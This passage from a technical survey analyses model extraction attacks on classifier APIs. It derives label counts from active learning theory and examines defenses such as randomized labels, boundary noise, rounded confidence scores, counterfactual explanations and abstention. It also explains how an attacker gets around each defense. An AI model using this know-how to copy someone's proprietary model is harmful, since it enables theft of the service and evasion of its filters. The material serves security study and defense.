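A² recovers the right cutoff on the victim with the exception. By Hoeffding's inequality, the attacker can use 738 random labels to estimate any one threshold's disagreement with the victim to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. Suppose for simplicity that the estimates are exact. The threshold at 0.5 then has an upper bound of 0.10 on its disagreement, and the attacker deletes every threshold that disagrees with the victim on more than 15 percent of inputs. This leaves cutoffs between 0.40 and 0.60. All of them accept the exception, so the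 attacker stops querying it and queries only the remaining region, where the victim behaves like an ordinary threshold. A second round with 738 labels narrows the cutoffs to between 0.48 and 0.52, and a third to between 0.496 and 0.504.

The total is 2,214 labels for a copy within 0.004 of the floor. Random querying would need about 461,000 labels for the same precision by the same crude inequality. The cautious method still uses far more labels than a binary search, which takes about nine.

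A² has to keep bounds for every candidate in H, which is rarely practical. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni's 2007 algorithm avoids this. For each new input x, the attacker fits two classifiers to the labels so far, one that must accept x and one that must reject it. If one fits much worse, the attacker infers the other's label for x without querying. Otherwise, the attacker queries x.

The inferred labels go into the data as if they were real. Some differ from the victim's, but this does no harm because, with high probability, an inferred label is the one that the best candidate gives, so adding it can only help that candidate against its rivals.

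The attacker still has to find the classifier in H with the fewest errors. For linear classifiers, this is NP-hard when no candidate fits every label. In practice, attackers minimize a surrogate loss instead, which weakens the guarantee.

### How close to the floor the labels stay cheap

The label count follows from the same halving argument as for CAL, with the victim replaced by h\*, the best member of H. Let θ be the disagreement coefficient of h\*, and suppose every survivor disagrees with the victim on at most a fraction ν + r of inputs. Since h\* disagrees with the victim on a fraction ν, each survivor disagrees with h\* on at most a fraction 2ν + r, so the region of disagreement has probability P ≤ θ(2ν + r).

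The attacker now wants to halve r. Inside the region, the mismatch is at most ν/P and the difference to be resolved is of order r/P. Putting these into the passive baseline for the misspecified case, (ν + ε)d/ε², gives a label count for this halving of order

P(ν + r)d/r² ≤ θ · d · (2ν + r)(ν + r)/r².

While r is larger than ν, this is a constant multiple of θ · d, as in the realizable case. Once r is well below ν, it is about 2θdν²/r² and quadruples with every further halving, so the last halving costs more than all the earlier ones together. The total is of order

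θ · d · (ν²/ε² + log(1/ε)),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni proved a bound of this form for their method. The table evaluates it for d = 10, θ = 5 and ν = 0.02, with base-2 logarithms and all constants set to 1.

| ε | Target fidelity | Random queries | Disagreement-based bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 120 | 168 |
| 0.02 | 96% | 1,000 | 332 |
| 0.01 | 97% | 3,000 | 532 |
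| 0.005 | 97.5% | 10,000 | 1,182 |
| 0.001 | 97.9% | 210,000 | 20,500 |
| 0.0001 | 97.99% | 20 million | 2 million |

Going from 88 to 97 percent fidelity roughly triples the bound, and going from 97 to 97.9 percent multiplies it by almost 40. The saving over random queries also levels off at a factor of 1/(θν), which is 10 here, because both counts now rise as 1/ε². If θ is 1/ν or more, this bound does not guarantee any saving close to the floor.

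An attacker free to choose ε would probably stop near ε = ν, where total disagreement is 2ν. If ε = αν for a fixed fraction α, the term θ · d · ν²/ε² becomes θ · d/α² and no longer depends on ν. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues state their guarantee for decision trees in this relative form.

### Why a fixed rule can look like noise

Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that no active learner can avoid the ν²/ε² term, and Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford raised the lower bound to order d · ν²/ε² in 2009. The victim in such a proof can be a rule that always gives the same answer to the same input.

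Suppose the attacker has only two candidates, thresholds at 0.45 and 0.55. The victim rejects everything below 0.45 and accepts everything above 0.55. It divides the scores in between into a million narrow stripes and gives each a fixed label, in no pattern that the attacker could know. It accepts either 53 or 47 percent of the stripes. If it accepts 53 percent, the lower threshold disagrees with the victim on 4.7 percent of all inputs and the higher one on 5.3 percent. If it accepts 47 percent, these figures are reversed.

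Querying the same stripe twice gives the attacker no new information, but querying a different stripe is like tossing a slightly biased coin again. The attacker needs about 750 labels from between the two cutoffs to find the direction of the bias with 95 percent confidence, or about 3,000 if the split is 51.5 to 48.5. Synthesizing queries doesn't help, because each query between the cutoffs reveals the label of only one stripe.

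With random queries, only one in ten lands between the cutoffs, so getting 750 useful labels takes 7,500 queries. The proportion of useful queries is about 2ν, so choosing the queries reduces the number needed from order ν/ε² to order ν²/ε², but no further. The factor d in the later lower bound comes from placing d such stretches side by side, each with its own unknown bias and 1/d of the probability. The relative bias in each stretch is still about ε/ν, so the attacker needs order ν²/ε² labels for each.

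Kääriäinen's theorem, as restated in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021), requires only that H contain two classifiers that agree on one input and disagree on infinitely many. Practically every class on real-valued features does. For any such H, some distribution and some fixed victim outside H force any active method to use on the order of (ν²/ε²) · log(1/δ) labels.

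The number of inputs has to be large because the attacker needs only one query to learn a fixed label. In their proof for random queries, Ben-David and colleagues therefore make all the difficulty come from inputs the learner has not yet sampled. If H has a finite diameter K, the attacker can query every input on which two candidates differ. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy prove that, for victims with fixed labels outside H, exponential savings hold under every distribution exactly when both K and the star number are finite. They add that hardly any class of interest satisfies both conditions.

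### Low-noise theorems

Many active learning theorems guarantee exponential savings despite noisy labels, but those that assume Massart or Tsybakov noise do not cover a misspecified attack. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives the standard definitions, and both require H to contain the best possible classifier, the one that gives each input its more likely label. Massart noise also requires the probability of an "accept" label to differ from 1/2 by at least some γ at every input. Tsybakov noise allows it to come close to 1/2, but only on a small share of inputs.

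A victim with fixed labels meets the first requirement perfectly, since its probabilities are all 0 or 1. But the best possible classifier is then the victim itself, so requiring H to contain it means ν = 0, and the attacker is back in the realizable case. The theorems become useful when the victim belongs to H and its owner randomizes some of the answers.

A related assumption, the Bernstein condition, can hold even when H doesn't contain the victim. It requires that, for some positive constant c, any candidate that differs from h\* on a fraction q of inputs disagrees with the victim on at least a fraction ν + c · q of all inputs. Candidates far from the best one must then be noticeably worse. For the victim with the exception, the worst case is the threshold at 0.75, which differs from the best threshold on 25 percent of inputs and is worse by 15 percentage points, so c = 0.6. In the striped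 example, the two candidates differ on 10 percent of inputs and one is worse by 0.6 percentage points, so c = 0.06.

According to Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, exponential savings return under this condition when θ is bounded, with a label count that grows as 1/c². The victim with the exception and the victim with the stripes both have a floor of about 5 percent. The exception is far from the cutoff, where the good candidates agree, so A² soon stops requesting labels there, while the stripes lie exactly where the candidates differ. An attacker can therefore infer little about a particular victim from the size of the floor alone. Nobody outside can tell in advance which kind of mismatch a victim has, and little is known about which real problems satisfy the condition.

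### Removing the disagreement coefficient

For almost twenty years the general upper bounds had a factor of θ, or something like it, in front of ν²/ε², and the lower bound did not. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, closed this gap with a new algorithm whose leading term has no such factor. It is smaller than the passive label count by a factor proportional to ν, for every class of finite VC dimension. In the terms used here, the leading term is of order

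ν² · (d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

which matches the lower bound.

The striped example suggests why this is possible. Suppose two candidates fit the victim about equally well but differ on a fraction q of inputs. Exactly one of them agrees with the victim on each of those inputs, so each candidate is wrong on about half of them. These mistakes contribute about q/2 to a good candidate's total error rate, which is roughly ν. If the attacker keeps finding such pairs and setting aside the inputs on which they differ, the isolated region can therefore only grow to about 2ν, whereas CAL's region of disagreement could be as large as 2θν.

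The isolated region has total probability 2ν, and detecting a difference of ε within it takes the attacker on the order of d · ν²/ε² labels. Outside the region, any two good candidates agree on almost all inputs, so the problem is close to the realizable case. Hanneke and colleagues describe this strategy, which isolates regions step by step, and use a version of it for random queries with Tsybakov noise.

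The full bound also has a lower-order term. Victims inside H are a special case, so under the worst distribution this term is at least the realizable lower bound for pool queries, which is of order min(s, 1/ε), where s is the star number. The realizable baseline d/ε can serve as an estimate of the term. With d = 10, ν = 0.02 and ε = 0.001, this gives 4,000 + 10,000 = 14,000 labels, compared with 20,500 for the older bound with θ = 5 and 210,000 for random queries.

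The difference is much larger for classes with a large θ. At θ = 50, the older bound is about 205,000, which guarantees almost no saving, while the new estimate is still 14,000. Trees with repeated features and neural networks, for which θ can be near 1/ε, now have a guaranteed saving for the first time, but the attacker only benefits when ε is well below ν. At ε = ν, the estimate for chosen queries is about half the passive baseline. In the realizable case, the worst distribution for these classes still allows no substantial saving.

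For a fixed victim, ν is constant, so the saving is a constant factor and the label count still grows as 1/ε². This agrees with an earlier negative result in Hanneke's *Activized Learning*, which describes a random-query method whose label count grows as 1/ε and proves that for every active method there is some noisy distribution on which the active method's count grows at least as fast. Hanneke and Yang had also found that under heavy noise, all classes of the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of labels in the worst case. When ε is far below the floor, the label count can therefore be estimated from ν, ε and d, without the hard work of finding θ.

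### Competing with the best possible attack

All these bounds are worst-case over victims, and most are also worst-case over input distributions, so a particular class and distribution may allow a much better attack. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* gives an algorithm that chooses which inputs in the region of disagreement to query, whereas A² samples them at random. For a pool of n inputs, its complexity measure is up to √n times smaller than the one for disagreement-based sampling, or 100 times smaller for a pool of 10,000, and it is never larger by more than a logarithmic factor.

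Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, compare their method with the best one that could exist for the same H and D. Let m\* be the number of queries that this best method needs. Their algorithm uses at most order

(m\* + log(1/δ)) · log(N/δ)

queries, where N is the number of candidates needed to approximate every member of H to within ν. The comparison allows the best method slightly different values of ν and ε, changed by constant factors.

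Their attacker gives every candidate a weight and never deletes any. After each answer, it multiplies the weight of every candidate that predicted a different label by e^(−1/100). The misleading label at 0.72 would therefore reduce the correct threshold's weight by about 1 percent, and later labels could make up for it. An input is informative if the weighted votes for its two labels are nearly equal. The attacker draws each query at random from a set of informative inputs instead of always choosing the most informative one, because the mismatch might be at that input.

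Price and Zhou also had to handle large clusters of similar but wrong candidates. If such a cluster holds most of the weight, the queries go only to inputs on which its members disagree, and the best candidate may look worse than they do on those inputs. When choosing the next queries, their algorithm therefore reduces the influence of any cluster that has too much weight.

An example with 1,024 candidates shows the possible gain over disagreement-based methods. The labels on 1,024 of the inputs encode the candidate's number in unary, and the labels on another ten encode it in binary. Querying those ten binary inputs identifies the victim. Because the candidates disagree on every input, disagreement-based methods query at random and take about a hundred queries on average just to reach the first binary input.

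The guarantee has serious limits for an actual attack. It requires ε to be at least a constant multiple of ν, so it covers only the values of ε that need few queries. Price and Zhou point out that A² has similar restrictions, since its exponential savings require ε > 16ν for thresholds and ε > √d · ν for linear classifiers on the sphere. The factor log N is also large. For linear classifiers it is of order d · log(1/ν), or about 130 for 20 features and ν = 0.01. Price and Zhou prove that avoiding a factor of this size is NP-hard in general. The running time also grows with the number of candidates, and the attacker has to know D.

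### Choosing the attacker's class

An attacker can lower the floor by choosing a richer class, but that raises d and usually θ. For the victim with the exception, the attacker could use the class of thresholds with at most one excluded interval. This class contains the victim, so ν = 0, but it has d = 3, compared with d = 1 for plain thresholds.

The richer class has a disagreement coefficient of 20, compared with 2 for the simpler class. As with victims that accept a rare interval, a candidate can move its excluded interval from the real exception to any other input by adding 0.05 to its error, so θ = 1/0.05. At tolerances above 0.05, θ(ε) for the richer class is 1/ε. The table applies the disagreement-based bound to both classes, with constants set to 1.

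| Target fidelity | Plain thresholds | Thresholds with one exception |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 100 |
| 94% | 63 | 203 |
| 94.5% | 215 | 228 |
| 94.9% | 5,020 | 253 |
| 99% | impossible | 399 |
| 99.9% | impossible | 598 |

The simple class is better up to about 94.5 percent. Its bound rises steeply close to the floor, but for this victim A² would need far fewer queries than the bound, because the exception is far from the cutoff. If the exception were next to the cutoff, the number of queries could actually rise that steeply.

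Giving the attacker's class more capacity than the victim needs also increases the number of labels required. If the class allows two excluded intervals, d = 5 and the spare interval raises θ(ε) to 1/ε. The attacker then again needs about d/ε labels, or 500 at 99 percent and 5,000 at 99.9 percent.

The attacker doesn't know ν beforehand, so one who starts with a small class may have to enlarge it after checking the copy on random inputs. The old labels are still correct, but they aren't a random sample. Almost all of them come from inputs on which classifiers in the small class still disagreed, and they can miss the inputs on which the larger class would do better. In the example, A² stops querying the exception after the first round.

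The attacker can also train copies from several classes and choose among them at the end. Making this choice with few labels is called active model selection, and it needs labels only for inputs on which the copies differ. Suppose two copies differ on 4 percent of inputs and one has a fidelity one percentage point higher. Where they differ, the better copy agrees with the victim 62.5 percent of the time. The attacker can identify it with 95 percent confidence using about 41 labels from those inputs, compared with about 1,000 from random queries. The 41 labels don't measure the better copy's fidelity, since both copies may be wrong wherever they agree.

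For large models, attackers usually fit scores by regression rather than search for the classifier with the fewest errors. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) analyzes this approach for any number of classes. The attacker minimizes a smooth, convex loss over a class of real-valued functions, which standard training methods do well. Earlier guarantees required the class to contain the best score function. The paper replaces that requirement with a weaker one for convex classes, and its final classifier combines the models fitted in successive rounds. Even so, under misspecification, the function with the smallest loss may not be the one that agrees with the victim most often. The gap between the two adds to the disagreement, and more labels don't reduce it.

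### A copy that may decline to answer

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy get around the lower bound by letting the copy abstain on some inputs. A wrong label still counts as a loss of 1, and an abstention counts as 1/2 − p, slightly less than the average loss of a random guess. The copy succeeds if its average loss is at most ν + ε. They compare it with the best classifier in H, which is not allowed to abstain.

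In the striped example, a copy can answer outside the disputed range and abstain on the 10 percent of inputs inside it. With p = 0.05, its loss is 0.45 · 0.10 = 0.045, less than the better threshold's 0.047. The attacker therefore no longer needs the 750 labels required to tell which threshold is better.

The general method runs a disagreement-based search and measures how often the surviving candidates disagree. Suppose two survivors have nearly equal observed error rates but differ on a fraction q of inputs. Each is wrong on about half of these, so abstaining on them gives a loss about p · q lower than using either candidate. The attacker can tell from the data whether p · q exceeds the statistical uncertainty about which candidate is better. If it does, the abstaining copy beats every member of H and the attack can stop. Otherwise all the survivors are close together, the region of disagreement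 is small if θ is, and the search continues with as few queries as in the realizable case.

The number of labels is at most of order

(θ(ε/p)/p²) · (d · log²(d/(pε)) + log²(1/δ)).

If θ is bounded, this is an exponential saving for any victim and any amount of mismatch. Because of the factor 1/p², the saving may appear only when ε is very small. For thresholds with p = ν = δ = 0.05 and constants of 1, the formula gives about 86,000 labels at ε = 0.001, more than the passive baseline's 51,000. At ε = 0.0001, it gives 126,000, while the baseline needs 5 million.

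Zhu describes an efficient version that uses regression on scores and the value-based disagreement coefficient. For finite sets of score functions, a further result makes the label count independent of ε. With one input and noisy labels, for example, the attacker needs only enough labels to tell whether the bias is large compared with p, and abstains if it is not. In Zhu and Nowak's version, the copy abstains only where the two labels are almost equally likely. A victim with fixed labels has no such inputs, so if the class of scores contains the victim, this copy always answers. Zhu and Nowak also extend the method to misspecified classes.

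The usefulness of an abstaining copy depends on what the attacker does with the inputs on which it abstains. An attacker who has to answer every input offline can guess at random on those inputs. If the copy abstains on a fraction a of inputs, guessing adds p · a to the disagreement. To keep this addition below ε, the attacker has to set p to about ε/a, which turns the factor 1/p² into a²/ε². In the striped example a is about 2ν, so this factor is of order ν²/ε², the same as the lower bound.

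If any two members of H differ on at most K inputs (the finite diameter in Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's theorem), the attacker can query every input on which the copy abstains and store the answers. This takes on the order of K · log K additional labels.

An attacker who wants a cheap substitute for a paid service can forward the open inputs to the victim. In the striped example, this gives a fidelity of 100 percent, which no threshold can reach, and cuts the number of paid queries by 90 percent. But the attacker keeps paying for as long as the copy is in use. After 100,000 inputs, the attacker has paid for about 10,000 labels, while 750 would have been enough to choose the better threshold, which disagrees with the victim on 4.7 percent of inputs.

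Abstention barely hinders an attacker who wants to evade a filter. The attacker needs one input that the victim accepts, and can pick it from the 90 percent of inputs that the copy classifies.

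## Answers that are noisier or richer than one label

The label counts so far assume that the victim answers every query with one truthful label. The company that runs the victim can instead flip some labels to slow attackers down, or return more than a label, such as a confidence score or an explanation, because customers want the extra information.

### Labels flipped at random

Suppose the server flips each label with probability ρ, below 1/2, and tosses a new coin for every query. The attacker can then send the same input many times and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues work out the cost in their Proposition 1. Let q be the number of labels that an attack needs without noise, and let the attacker send each of its q inputs r times. By a Chernoff bound, a majority answer is wrong with probability at most e^(−r(1−2ρ)²/8). Setting this to δ/q makes all q majority answers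 correct with probability at least 1 − δ, and gives

r = 8/(1 − 2ρ)² · ln(q/δ).

The whole attack takes q · r queries and succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, because the noise-free attack can also fail.

The logarithm comes from making each label nearly certain before moving on. A noise-tolerant binary search avoids it by reweighting the possible cutoffs after each answer, much as Price and Zhou's method reweights its candidates. For linear classifiers, Chen, Hassani and Karbasi's *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016) gives a method called dimension coupling, which splits the search for a weight vector with d coordinates into d − 1 smaller searches and combines their results. It needs about d · log(1/ε) queries, times a factor that depends only on ρ. A modified perceptron algorithm needs on the order of d/(1 − 2ρ)² · log(1/ε) labels,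 up to logarithmic factors, and still works if the flip probability varies between inputs but never exceeds ρ.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested dimension coupling on a linear victim with 64 features at ρ = 0.4. Reaching a geometric error of 0.0001 took 36,546 queries, or $3.65 at Amazon's prices, compared with 900 queries and $0.09 without noise. For q = 900 and δ = 0.05, Proposition 1 requires 1,960 repetitions of each input, or 1.76 million queries, 48 times as many as the test used. Part of the gap comes from a loose constant in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality allows 2 instead of 8, which reduces the total to 441,000 queries.

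The 900 queries came from a different algorithm, so the ratio of 41 doesn't isolate the effect of noise. Information theory gives a more reliable comparison. A label flipped with probability 0.4 carries at most 0.029 bits about the true label, so the one-bit-per-label bound rises by a factor of about 34. The measured ratio is close to this increase, which applies to the minimum number of queries for any attack. The table compares the two factors for other values of ρ, again with q = 900 and δ = 0.05.

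| Flip probability ρ | Repetitions per input under Proposition 1 | Factor by which the information bound rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 122 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 218 | 3.6 |
| 0.4 | 1,960 | 34 |

This defense also makes the answers less accurate for honest customers. At ρ = 0.4, a victim classifier that is 95 percent accurate returns the right answer only 59 percent of the time. At ρ = 0.05, the service remains usable, but a good attack may need only about 40 percent more queries.

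With more than two classes, majority voting can tolerate even more noise. If a ten-class victim gives a wrong label 60 percent of the time and its errors are spread evenly, the true label appears in 40 percent of the answers and each wrong label in about 7 percent.

### Noise that stays the same when the query is repeated

A server can prevent this averaging by fixing the coin toss for each input, for example by computing it from the input and a secret key. Repeating a query then returns the same answer. The attacker is now copying a new, deterministic victim that lies outside H, so the problem is misspecified, with a mismatch floor of ν = ρ. If ρ = 0.05, practically no linear copy can match the server's answers on more than 95 percent of inputs.

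An attacker who wants the original classifier f, without the flips, is in a better position. If the features are continuous, a tiny change to an input produces a new coin toss and almost always leaves f's label the same, so the attacker can take a majority vote over neighboring inputs. A candidate that differs from f on a fraction q of inputs disagrees with the server on

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · q.

So f is still the best member of H, and the Bernstein condition from the misspecified case holds with c = 1 − 2ρ. Fixed flips protect better when the inputs are a few categorical fields, because such inputs have no close neighbors.

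### Noise concentrated at the boundary

Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang proposed a defense in 2014 that adds noise mainly near the decision boundary, where an attacker sends queries. For each query to a linear victim, the server draws a new weight vector from a normal distribution centered on a good one and uses it to label the input. Inputs far from the boundary almost always get the same label, while inputs close to it get either label with nearly equal probability.

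This defense defeated both of the query-synthesis attacks that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried. Those attacks send most of their queries close to the boundary. On the inputs chosen by dimension coupling, the average flip probability was about 1/2, so majority votes don't help there.

A much simpler learner still succeeded. The attacker draws m inputs uniformly from the unit sphere, multiplies each by its label (+1 or −1), averages the results, and uses the direction of the average as the copy. Contributions along the boundary cancel by symmetry, while those in the direction of the true weight vector add up because every label is correct at least half the time. In the experiments, this took at most about 10,000 queries for a geometric error of 0.1, or 97 percent fidelity if all directions are equally likely, and about ten million for an error of 0.001. These counts depend on using a constant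 at least 100 times smaller than the one in the proof, which is about 2,200.

The defense therefore replaces log(1/ε) with roughly 1/ε², whichever queries the attacker chooses. In the fraud filter with uniform scores, suppose the server redraws the cutoff for every query with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two possible centers for the cutoff that lie very close together then give nearly the same answer probabilities at every score. By the Cramér–Rao bound, estimating the center to a standard error of s takes at least (π/2) · (0.05/s)² labels. That is 39 labels for s = 0.01 and 3,900 for s = 0.001, compared with seven and ten for binary search without noise.

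In this example, 4 percent of the server's answers differ from those of the unrandomized filter. Flipping 4 percent of labels regardless of the score would harm honest customers just as much but raise the information bound by only a third, so it is clearly better to put the noise at the boundary. But this noise forces an attacker to use many more labels only if they want a copy far more precise than the service itself. An attacker content with 99 percent fidelity needs a few dozen labels.

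### Confidence scores

For a two-class logistic regression, the service may return the probability s = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + β))) along with the label. Taking ln(s/(1 − s)) recovers w·x + β, so each answer gives a linear equation in the unknown weights w and offset β. With p features there are p + 1 unknowns, so p + 1 queries are enough. The attacker can choose them in advance and send them as one batch, and the number of queries does not depend on the target error ε.

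Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and 113 at most, to copy each logistic regression they attacked this way. The copies matched the original models on every input tested. An attack that used only labels took about 2,050 queries on average.

Rounding the scores gives the defender only limited protection. A score with two decimals still carries up to 6.7 bits. Near s = 0.5, rounding to two decimals changes ln(s/(1 − s)) by at most 0.02, and the attacker can average out such errors with extra queries. At s = 0.99, the same rounding can change it by as much as 0.7, so inputs near the boundary are the most useful to the attacker. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments on multiclass models, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but it still worked far better than an attack that used only labels.

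With c classes, a logistic model has c(p + 1) parameters and each answer contains c probabilities. For the common softmax form, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is again linear in the features, so in principle p + 1 exact answers are still enough, however many classes there are. For a victim with five classes and 105 features, that would be 106 queries. Tramèr and colleagues instead used a general-purpose solver, which needed 530 queries, one for each parameter, to match every test input. On a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, their solver produced a copy that reached 98.7 percent fidelity on test inputs with 2,225 queries and 99.96 percent with 11,125, although for networks the solver can get stuck on a wrong solution.

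If a victim with c classes returns only the label, each answer carries at most log₂ c bits, or 2.3 for five classes. The information bound is lower by that factor than for two classes, but with five classes the attacker may have to find up to ten boundaries instead of one. Tramèr and colleagues found the hundredfold gap between labels and scores on multiclass softmax victims like these.

### Counterfactual explanations

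Some services explain a rejection by giving a counterfactual, the closest input with the opposite label. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows that how much a counterfactual reveals about a linear victim model depends on how the service measures distance.

Suppose the boundary is the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 3 and the attacker asks about the point (3, 0). With Euclidean distance, the counterfactual is (1.8, 0.6). The shortest path to a line is perpendicular to it, so the change of (−1.2, 0.6) gives the weights (2, −1), up to scale. The counterfactual lies on the boundary, so the offset is 2 · 1.8 − 0.6 = 3. One counterfactual therefore reveals the boundary, and one label is enough to determine which side is which. The same holds in any number of dimensions and for every distance whose norm is differentiable away from zero.

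If the service minimizes the largest change to any feature, the counterfactual is (2, 1). Both features move by 1, which reveals only the signs of the weights. If it minimizes the sum of the changes, the counterfactual is (1.5, 0), which reveals only that the first feature has the largest weight. In both cases the attacker still gets one point on the boundary per query, and p + 1 well-chosen queries are enough.

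Robust counterfactuals stay valid under small changes, so they lie a fixed margin beyond the boundary. An attacker who knows the margin can correct for it, but needs one extra label query per counterfactual query to learn which side of the boundary the starting point is on. For 20 features, the total is at most 42 queries, compared with a lower bound of about 140 at ε = 0.001 when the victim returns only labels.

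These counts assume exact counterfactuals and features that can take any real value. Otto and colleagues point out that services often compute counterfactuals with heuristics that miss the closest point. They also leave open the case where some features, such as a customer's age, cannot change.

### Victims that abstain

Gaikwad studies a filter with a third answer, "abstain", which in practice might send a transaction to manual review. When the filter accepts or rejects, its answer is truthful. It may abstain on at most a fraction a of ordinary traffic. Under random abstention, a separate coin toss determines whether it answers each query. Under boundary abstention, it abstains whenever the input lies within a distance t of the boundary.

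Boundary abstention is designed to stop people who already know the filter and want to get an input just past it. If t is large enough, no input near the boundary is accepted. In 200 simulated trials on each of two tasks, with up to 50 queries per trial, boundary abstention stopped such an adversary every time. Random abstention on 30 percent of queries never did, because the adversary can try again.

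Against an attacker who wants a copy, the ranking is supposed to reverse. Random abstention only erases some labels, so CAL still works, and Gaikwad gives the query count as

θ · d · log(1/ε)/(1 − a),

up to logarithmic factors. For boundary abstention the count is of order d · log(1/ε), because each abstention tells the attacker that the boundary is near. When θ is close to its maximum of 1/ε, random abstention would make copying more expensive by a factor of about 1/ε.

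Only the upper bound for random abstention holds for every input distribution, although the theorem states that the rate is tight for all of them. The proof of the lower bound constructs a distribution that puts a probability of order ε on d points that H shatters and the rest where all candidates agree. Elsewhere, Gaikwad describes the 1/ε gap as a worst case over distributions. For other distributions, the formula can be much too high. On the uniform sphere, for example, margin-based learning avoids the factor θ.

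Even on the constructed distribution, the proof assumes that a query hits each of the d points with probability of order ε/d, which is true of random draws. But the model allows an attacker to choose inputs, and such an attacker would query the d points directly and learn all their labels with about d/(1 − a) queries.

The proof for boundary abstention gives another reason to doubt the gap. It assumes that the attacker knows d lines through the input space, with at most one label change along each, and it runs a binary search on each line. Every label halves the remaining stretch and an abstention only ends the search early, so the same search works with labels alone. Under random abstention, the attacker repeats each query until a label arrives, which takes d · log₂(1/ε)/(1 − a) queries on average. Gaikwad concedes this for the one-dimensional filter, but the argument covers every class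 that meets this assumption about the lines. The large gap therefore arises only if the attacker is limited to pool queries under random abstention but can synthesize queries under boundary abstention.

Intervals do not meet the condition, because the label changes twice along a line. Boxes and most trees do not meet it either, although Gaikwad lists both as meeting it. For an interval of width w, boundary abstention helps the attacker's search only slightly. The victim can accept some inputs only if t is below w/2, so the stretch where an answer reveals that the interval is nearby is less than twice as wide as the interval.

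The theorem also requires t to be of order ε. With uniform scores and ε = 0.01, the filter could abstain on only about 1 percent of traffic. If it abstains on 30 percent, an abstention locates the cutoff only to within 0.15. The attacker can then use about fourteen queries to find the two edges of the abstention zone and take their midpoint, but this fails if the edges are blurred.

Abstentions can help an attacker when labels near the boundary are unreliable. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, 2016) considers labelers that make more mistakes and abstain more often as inputs approach the boundary. If the abstention rate keeps rising all the way to the boundary, the learner can find the boundary from the abstentions alone, with substantially fewer queries. If the rate levels off near the boundary, the learner has to rely on the noisy labels and loses this advantage. A company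 that randomizes labels near the boundary could therefore undo much of the protection by also abstaining there.

### Measured gaps on seven tasks

The extraction experiments in Gaikwad use counterfactuals in place of abstentions. The victim and the copy are both logistic regressions, and the queries are random inputs from a pool. In one condition the victim returns only labels, and in the other it also returns the closest point across the boundary. The table gives the reported ratio of the number of queries needed to reach 98 percent fidelity in the two conditions.

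| Task | Features | Labels only, relative to labels with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Income from census records | 68 | more than 25 |
| Question type (TREC) | 384 | 40 |
| Movie review sentiment (SST-2) | 384 | 200 |
| Toxic comments | 384 | 200 |
| Sports news (AG News) | 384 | about 5 |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 (MNIST) | 784 | about 5 |
| T-shirt or pullover (Fashion-MNIST) | 784 | about 10 |

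These ratios are probably coarse. For the income task, Gaikwad lists errors at budgets of 5, 50, 200, 1,000 and 5,000 queries, and each of the seven ratios in the table equals the ratio of two of those budgets. With labels only, the income copy's disagreement was 2.4 percent after 1,000 queries and 0.5 percent after 5,000. With counterfactuals, its disagreement was 9.5 percent after 50 queries and 1.8 percent after 200. By interpolation, the copy reaches 98 percent agreement after about 1,200 queries with labels only and about 190 with counterfactuals, a ratio of about six rather than 25.

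In another respect the ratios are far too low. The counterfactuals in these experiments are exact Euclidean projections onto a linear boundary, so by the result of Otto and colleagues, one is enough to recover the victim model. The attacker instead adds the counterfactuals to the training data and fits a logistic regression, which needs hundreds of queries. The label-only attack is slow for a similar reason. Its disagreement with the victim fell more slowly than 1/n on six of the seven tasks, with fitted exponents between 0.32 and 0.80, and Gaikwad attributes this to the loss that logistic regression minimizes.

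Only the income-task comparison includes ActiveThief, a published label-only attack that queries the inputs on which the current copy is least certain. Its disagreement was 5.3 percent after 200 queries and 0.6 percent after 1,000. By the same interpolation, it reaches 98 percent fidelity after about 410 queries, roughly twice as many as the attack with counterfactuals needs.

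## Comparing the bounds with measured attacks

The theory should apply best to a linear victim model that returns its true labels and accepts any input. In that case, the attacker's hypothesis class contains the victim, the VC dimension is about the number of features, and the attacker can synthesize queries to avoid the problems caused by unfavorable input distributions. Trees and neural networks meet fewer of these conditions.

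### Linear victims

Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained linear classifiers on public datasets and then copied them from labels alone. Their learner keeps an approximation of the version space. In each round it updates the approximation by solving a convex optimization problem, then constructs an input whose label will shrink the version space quickly. It stops when the copy's weight vector is within a chosen geometric error of the victim's.

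The largest victim, trained on handwritten digits, had 64 features. Copying it to a geometric error of 0.0001 took 900 queries. The theoretical growth rate with a constant of 1, d · log₂(1/ε), gives about 850. For geometric error, the one-bit-per-label argument gives a lower bound of 1 + (d − 1) · log₂(1/(2ε)), or 775 labels, for any attack that works on every linear victim. The measured attack used only about 16 percent more.

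| Geometric error on the digits victim | Labels used | d · log₂(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0077 | 493 | 449 |
| 0.001 | 700 | 638 |
| 0.0001 | 900 | 850 |

The error halved with every 60 to 70 labels at both the start and end of this range, so it fell exponentially. A passive learner, which queries at random, would need about two million labels for the same precision. For a classifier trained on breast cancer data, the attack took 300 labels to reach an error of 0.001 and 400 to reach 0.0001. If the data is the 30-feature dataset that comes with scikit-learn, the formula gives 299 and 399 labels.

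The choice of algorithm still matters. An older attack by Lowd and Meek uses line searches and slows down when one of the victim's weights is very small. It made 1,879 queries to the digits victim and ended with a geometric error of 0.665, which corresponds to a fidelity of 78 percent if all input directions are equally likely.

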